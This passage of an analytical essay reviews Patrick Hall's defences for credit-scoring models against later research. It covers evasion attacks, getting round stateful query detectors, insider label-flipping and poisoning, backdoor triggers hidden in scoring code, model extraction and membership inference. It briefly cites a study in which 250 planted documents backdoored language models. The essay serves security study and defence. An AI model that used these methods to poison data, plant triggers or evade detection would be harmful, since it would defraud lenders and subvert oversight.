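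Testers can also give unrealistic attacks less weight. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, give full weight to successful attacks within a set distance of the original record and less weight to those beyond it. At twice that distance, a successful attack counts for a tenth as much. Their tool would penalise Hall's enormous payments for being far from the original values, but it would not detect that a payment exceeded the credit limit, because its validity checks cover only categories.

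Borrowers have more freedom to change free text than any other input. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, found that small wording changes that preserved the meaning of a loan description could substantially alter a model's output. Hall's models do not take text as input, so they do not have this problem.

### Detecting false inputs

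Hall proposes several defences that monitor the data coming into a model. One of them, activation analysis, compares how often live cases reach each part of the model with how often training cases did. In a tree-based model, each tree sorts cases into final groups called leaves. A leaf that held 0.1% of the training data but receives 75% of the live cases in an hour would be a warning sign. This could reveal a wave of similar attacks, but one forged application would hardly change the percentages.

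Anomaly detection checks each record separately. Hall suggests using an autoencoder, a model that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually poor for records unlike those in the training data. This should flag a $634,199 payment on a card with a $40,000 limit, but it may miss an impersonator, who copies an ordinary customer to avoid detection.

A cruder check did not help in *FraudBench*. Before scoring, Zeng and colleagues moved any number more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. They measured the result with PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks the cases it is meant to detect. A random ranking would score about 0.2 here. The attack reduced PR-AUC from 0.308 to 0.105, and the check left it at 0.105. Adversarial training, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data, raised it to 0.316.

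Adversarial training can look more effective than it is, though. In experiments by Niewzwaag and colleagues, it raised the neural network's AUC under one attack to 0.952, compared with the 0.901 it had scored with no attack. The attack changed inputs by a fixed amount, and only for defaulters, so the model could learn to treat the change as a sign of default. An attacker who knew this could vary the size of the changes. Training on that attack also did little against random corruption of the inputs.

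Hall suggests screening for near-duplicates to catch attackers using trial and error. The lender counts how many similar records the model has received recently and intervenes if there are too many. The lender could also store the count as a security-aware feature, an input such as "num_similar_queries" that is useless at first but becomes informative as the model is used. Any count above zero could send a case to a person, and a later version of the model could learn to give high counts a negative outcome.

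A few months after Hall's article, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presented a similar defence that keeps a history of queries, along with a way around it. Later research, much of it on images, has continued to produce both defences and ways around them. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such defences have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attackers who adjust the direction and size of their changes so that no two queries look too similar.

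*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts if the defence checks each account separately. It adds that such defences may flag harmless queries that happen to be alike, such as successive frames from a security camera. This could be a serious problem in lending, where many honest customers have nearly identical records. Having staff review the flagged applications takes time, but training the model to score them lower would penalise people for resembling other applicants.

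### Are interpretable models harder to attack?

In the O'Reilly article, Hall writes that interpretable models "could be seen as harder to hack" because people can see how they work. But in the sensitivity notebook, he notes that the "dependable behavior" of his constrained GBM could make it more susceptible to adversarial examples. Both can be true, because understanding a model helps a lender notice strange predictions and also shows an attacker which way to push each input.

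Research on malware detection gives the best case for monotonic models. Attackers can easily add material to a malicious program, but removing parts may stop it working. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that if an attacker can only raise the model's inputs, and the danger score never falls when an input rises, then nothing the attacker adds can lower the score.

Monotonic constraints can lower detection rates, and they guard against changes in only one direction. *More Is Never Less* (2026) cites earlier work in which monotonic GBMs detected about 13% less malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic models did best against insertions, but that models trained to resist both insertions and deletions held up better against unrestricted attackers. Loan applicants are more like the unrestricted attackers, because they can overstate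 their income as easily as understate it. A monotonic constraint on income stops them from gaining by understating it, but also guarantees that overstating it will never hurt them.

Evidence on other interpretable models is mixed. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), an interpretable model that predicts the emotion in music lost less accuracy under attack than two opaque ones. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found no such advantage for models that explain how they read a ballot by comparing parts of it with training examples. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) argues that models built around a small set of human-readable concepts give attackers a smaller and clearer target.

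The credit results are mixed too. In the tests by Niewzwaag and colleagues, one attack cut the share of defaulters caught by logistic regression, the kind of linear model Hall uses as a benchmark, from 76% to 65%. The neural network's share fell from 77% to 70%, so the simpler model was no more robust. A student project at Aalborg University, *Security and robustness of automated credit decision algorithms*, found logistic regression significantly more robust than XGBoost, the software Hall uses for his constrained GBM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) also found XGBoost highly susceptible to random searches guided by its scores, though on cybersecurity data. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of interpretability, because the models differ in many other ways.

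A customer might be able to exploit Hall's constraints on the monthly bills. He set his constraints from correlations, however weak, so all six bills have a decreasing one. With everything else equal, a larger bill can never raise a customer's predicted risk and may lower it. Customers can control the bill, unlike PAY_0, simply by spending. Anyone who reads the list of constraints can see this, so the lender has a good chance of fixing it before release, but a customer who obtained the list would know to spend more.

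## How could a model be poisoned or copied, and would Hall's defences work?

Unlike customers, employees can often change the data a model learns from or the code that runs it. Outsiders can sometimes copy a model, or learn who was in its training data, just by collecting its predictions. Hall covered all these attacks in March 2019, but some of his terms have since gone out of use.

### Hall's terms and current ones

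The US agency NIST now publishes a standard vocabulary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks on prediction models by what they violate: integrity, availability or privacy. Hall's terms correspond roughly as follows:

| Attack | Hall's term in 2019 | NIST's term in 2025 | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing training data to favour or harm certain people | Data poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Permission to edit the data |
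| Planting a pattern that forces a prediction | Watermark attack | Backdoor | Permission to edit the code or the data |
| Copying a model | Inversion by surrogate model | Model extraction | Many predictions |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Membership inference | Membership inference | Predictions, and a record to test |

"Inversion" now usually means reconstructing training data from a model. Hall was using the newer terms by September 2019, in his report with Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues.

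His use of "availability" is more likely to mislead. In the O'Reilly article, an attacker violates a model's integrity by forcing a false prediction that benefits them, and its availability by forcing one that hurts others, such as denying a group loans they deserve. This sense probably comes from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which Hall lists as a reference. The paper studies spam filters, where an availability attack makes the filter block legitimate email.

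Vassilev and colleagues use "availability poisoning" for attacks that damage a model's predictions across the board, so an attack on one group would count as an integrity violation. They say availability poisoning usually shows up in standard measures such as AUC and F1. But those measures can't be relied on to reveal Hall's kind of availability attack, because harming a few hundred people may barely change them.

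### An insider who edits the training data

In *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!*, Hall imagines someone who takes a job at a small, disorganised lender where one person can edit the training data, build models and deploy them. At a large firm, they might collect those permissions gradually. They then alter the data so the model offers large loans to people they like or small ones to people they dislike.

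The simplest way to poison a model is to change labels in its training data. In Hall's test data, 33% of customers with a one-month delay defaulted, which is above his cutoff of 0.25. Suppose an insider finds 100 such customers in the training data who resemble a friend, and 33 of them defaulted. Changing nine defaults to payments reduces the rate to 24%, below the cutoff. With about 21,000 training customers, nine changed labels would hardly move the AUC. The GBM could learn the change if its trees separate this group from everyone else, which is plausible with trees up to 15 levels deep.

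A monotonic constraint on PAY_0 would not prevent this, because the model could still give late payers the same risk score as otherwise identical punctual payers.

Vassilev and colleagues describe research on a very similar attack, subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker picks a group that shares certain inputs and flips labels within it. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of false records depends on the size of the group. The research also includes an impossibility result, so no defence can be expected to work in every case.

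In a 2025 study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents that taught language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried, while 100 were not. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that the largest model had over 20 times more training data than the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

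The researchers do not know whether this holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the figure of 250 cannot be applied to a credit model. But both lines of research suggest that a lender should not feel safe just because an insider could alter only a tiny percentage of the data.

### Removing harmful rows and checking staff

One of Hall's proposed defences is Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI, which removes training rows that make a model less accurate. Barreno and colleagues developed it for a spam filter. For each new row z, they calculate

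Δ(z) = A(T + z) − A(T)

where T is a small training set and A is the number of cases that a model trained on that set gets right in a separate quiz set. They do this separately for spam and legitimate email, average the results over several pairs of training and quiz sets, and reject z if it does much more damage than ordinary rows do.

They tested RONI against two attacks. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate email. RONI caught every one of these messages and wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary ones. In a focused attack, the attacker uses words from one particular email they want the filter to block. RONI caught only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the target email, and 25% when they had guessed all of them. Even when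 the attacker had guessed every word, RONI only reduced the share of target emails marked as spam from 86% to 66%.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, an earlier paper by the same group (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues), explains the difference by noting that a focused attack targets a future email, so its effects may not show in the training data. The effects of an insider's attempt to help one friend may be similarly hard to see, because the false rows barely affect predictions for anyone else.

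RONI also depends on correct quiz labels. If the insider has changed those as well, a false row can improve the measured accuracy, and RONI will keep it. RONI also increased training time about a hundredfold in the spam experiments.

Hall also suggests that lenders score their own employees, consultants and contractors and look for unusually good results. He calls this check self-reflection. It takes little effort, doesn't require data on whether loans were repaid, and focuses on the people with inside access. But staff may score well because they have steady salaries, so the lender needs a comparison, such as their scores from an older model. The check would also miss an insider who was helping a friend outside the company.

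Hall also suggests disparate impact analysis, which compares how a model treats different demographic groups. Many banks already do this for fair lending. It could expose an attack that harms women or older customers, but probably not one that favours a small group spread across these categories.

### Can debugging detect poisoning?

Hall recommends residual analysis for investigating a suspected attack. He advises looking carefully at large residuals, which often belong to people who "should not have gotten a loan, but did".

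Suppose a poisoned model predicts a 0.05 probability that the insider's friend will default, and the friend defaults. The residual is −ln(0.05), or 3.0, which is large enough to notice, but the lender has already lost the money. If the insider can also change the recorded outcome to a payment, the residual becomes −ln(0.95), or 0.05, and the prediction looks accurate.

Residuals could also help find false labels before a model goes into use. Suppose a model trained on clean data gives someone with a two-month delay a 0.71 chance of default, but the insider has changed that customer's label to a payment. The residual is −ln(0.29), or about 1.24. But 29% of Hall's test customers with a two-month delay did pay, and an honest payer with the same score has the same residual. A cluster of these cases among records that one employee had edited would be much stronger evidence of tampering.

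A benchmark model trained on the same data can learn the same fault. A linear model has some protection against a narrow attack, because nine false labels barely change a weight fitted to thousands of customers. It might still rate the friend as risky and disagree with the GBM. But if the insider relabelled a large share of all late payers, both models would shift together and the disagreement could disappear.

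Hall recognises part of this problem when he recommends a benchmark trained on a trusted data source. But he does not set a similar condition for residual analysis, which needs trustworthy outcomes just as much.

A lender with a trusted record of repayments could find all nine changes more directly, by comparing that record with the training labels, without using a model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, including access controls and ways to verify where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. Debugging is more useful when the lender has no independent record, but its results are also hardest to trust in that case.

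Hall and his co-authors take a more favourable view of debugging in *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter of the 2023 book. They write that textbook assessment will not detect the main security threats but that newer debugging techniques can help. They underrate textbook measures as a way to detect broad poisoning, which usually lowers scores on those measures if the test data is clean. Narrow poisoning can escape both textbook measures and debugging.

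### A trigger hidden in the scoring code

In Hall's watermark attack, someone edits the production code, which turns a live application into a prediction. They add a rule that returns the result they want for an unlikely combination of inputs. Hall's example is an age of 0 with 99 years at the same address, and the example in the synopsis is more years in a job than years of age. An attacker could also add a rule that prevents a certain group from ever getting a good result.

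The model itself has not changed, so testing the data scientists' own copy would reveal nothing. The lender has to test the program it actually uses.

Most research on backdoors concerns a different method, in which the attacker plants the trigger in the training data. Hall mentions something similar under data poisoning. In his example, an insider adds a harmless-looking column whose values later alter the predictions. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on malware detectors, including GBMs. The researchers chose small triggers using explanation tools, which Hall recommends for debugging, and did not need to change any labels. Some methods for cleaning poisoned training data failed against the attack.

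Data integrity constraints, which reject impossible inputs, would stop both of Hall's examples if the check runs first and the attacker cannot edit it. But an attacker who knows the rules can choose a combination that is rare but possible. Anomaly detection might catch some of these.

Random testing is unlikely to find a complicated trigger. Suppose each input has 100 equally likely values. A trigger that needs exact values for two inputs would come up about 100 times in a million random rows. One that needs exact values for four would have about a 1% chance of coming up even once. Hall's random attack would do worse, because the mistake in his code makes every input rise together, so it would never combine a very low age with a very long time at one address.

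Hall's best defence here is version control, which records every change to the code and who made it. It does not stop an authorised employee from adding a bad rule, so someone else has to review the changes. The lender also has to confirm that the program in use matches the approved version. The lender could also rerun past applications through a protected copy of the approved version and investigate any whose score differs from the original.

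### Copying a model through its predictions

To copy a model, an attacker sends it many records, collects the predictions and trains a surrogate model on both. They could then sell similar predictions at a lower price, or practise other attacks on the copy without the owner noticing. Sometimes they do not need to query the model. Hall cites journalists at ProPublica, who matched predictions from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, with data from elsewhere.

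The number of queries depends on the type of model and on how much each answer reveals. A linear credit model with 23 inputs calculates

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

where p is the predicted probability of default and the w's are the weights. If the attacker knows how the lender prepares the inputs and receives p exactly, each query gives one equation. With 24 suitably different queries, they can solve for all 24 weights.

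A simple benchmark can therefore be much easier to steal than a GBM. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible in general, and that even building an equivalent one can take too much computation to be practical. But an attacker may settle for a rough copy.

Hall's residual notebook gives an idea of how accurate a rough copy could be. The small tree he trained on the residuals of customers who paid was in effect a surrogate of the GBM, and it explained about 89% of the variation. But Hall trained it on thousands of real customer records, which an outsider might not have.

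Hall recommends that lenders train surrogates on their own model's predictions as a white-hat exercise, to see how accurate the copies are and what an attacker could learn from them, such as how to impersonate someone who would get a good result. The exercise does not stop the model from leaking information, but the lender can use the results to decide how much to release with each prediction.

Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues suggest giving users a rating of low, medium or high instead of an exact confidence score. An attacker could not then solve the equations above directly, but honest users would also get less information. An ordinary loan applicant may only learn whether the lender said yes or no. Companies that sell predictions online are at greater risk, and researchers have extracted models from services run by BigML and Amazon.

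Hall also proposes authentication and throttling, which limits how quickly each user can get predictions. A limit of 1,000 a day would not protect the linear model, since 24 queries are enough. With that limit, a million-query attack would take almost three years from one account but only ten days from 100 accounts, so throttling works best if authentication makes extra accounts hard to get. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits. Barreno and colleagues thought that limiting feedback would make attackers work harder but could never remove every source of information.

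In the synopsis, Hall also suggests "forensic watermarks", subtle additions to a model's predictions that could help its owner investigate a theft. They are unrelated to the watermark attacks he describes.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference is most harmful when being in the training data is itself sensitive. A person's presence in Hall's credit data reveals only that they had a credit card in Taiwan in 2005. If a lender trained a model only on people who had gone bankrupt, a person's presence in the data would reveal their bankruptcy.

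In a two-layer attack Hall describes, the attacker first trains a surrogate of the target model. They know which records they used, so they can train a second model to distinguish those records from others by the surrogate's predictions. They then use the second model to judge whether a record was in the target's training data. The attack can work because models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones.

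Vassilev and colleagues describe a simpler method that uses the loss on a single prediction, which in Hall's examples is the residual. The attacker needs to know a person's inputs and true outcome. If the loss is below the average for the training data, the attacker guesses that the person was in it. When false alarms must be kept rare, this attack is about as precise as one that trains thousands of imitation models.

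A lender can use the same calculation as a test, which supports Hall's claim that debugging tools also serve security. If average log loss is much lower for training customers than for those held back, an attacker could probably work out who was in the training data. A small gap would not prove the model safe, because a few unusual customers might still be identifiable.

Hall suggests logging and investigating live records that are extremely similar to those used in development. This could reveal an outsider testing a list of names, but a bank that regularly rescores its own customers would get many false alarms.

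Private models offer stronger protection. Hall mentions PATE, which trains several models on separate parts of the data and then trains a final model on their combined answers, with noise added. The formal guarantee for such methods is differential privacy. In its basic form, it requires that

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

where M is the training method, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. When ε is small, adding or removing one person hardly changes what an attacker could see.

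The noise usually reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose a large ε. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, which makes e^ε about 330 million, so the formula by itself guarantees very little. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing privacy by attacking the model. They add that differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model.

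### Attacks on real systems

Hall wrote in the synopsis that many practitioners he had talked to expected these attacks to happen eventually. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, but they describe three real cases. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails trying to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, causing the VirusTotal service to misclassify it.

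All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them. Hall was writing about models trained on fixed data, which an attacker would normally need to access before training. The cases show that poisoning happens, but they are weak evidence of how often an insider at a lender would try it.

The 2023 chapter still includes insider manipulation among its main threats, but it opens with an example of outsiders, Islamic State operatives who blurred their logos to get past social media filters. It also gives more prominence to malicious code hidden in third-party software, models and data. In 2019, Hall discussed the danger of outside software packages only as a general concern. The O'Reilly book groups attacks into those that manipulate a model's outputs and those that extract information, which is closer to NIST's usage than his earlier distinction between attackers helping themselves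 and hurting others.
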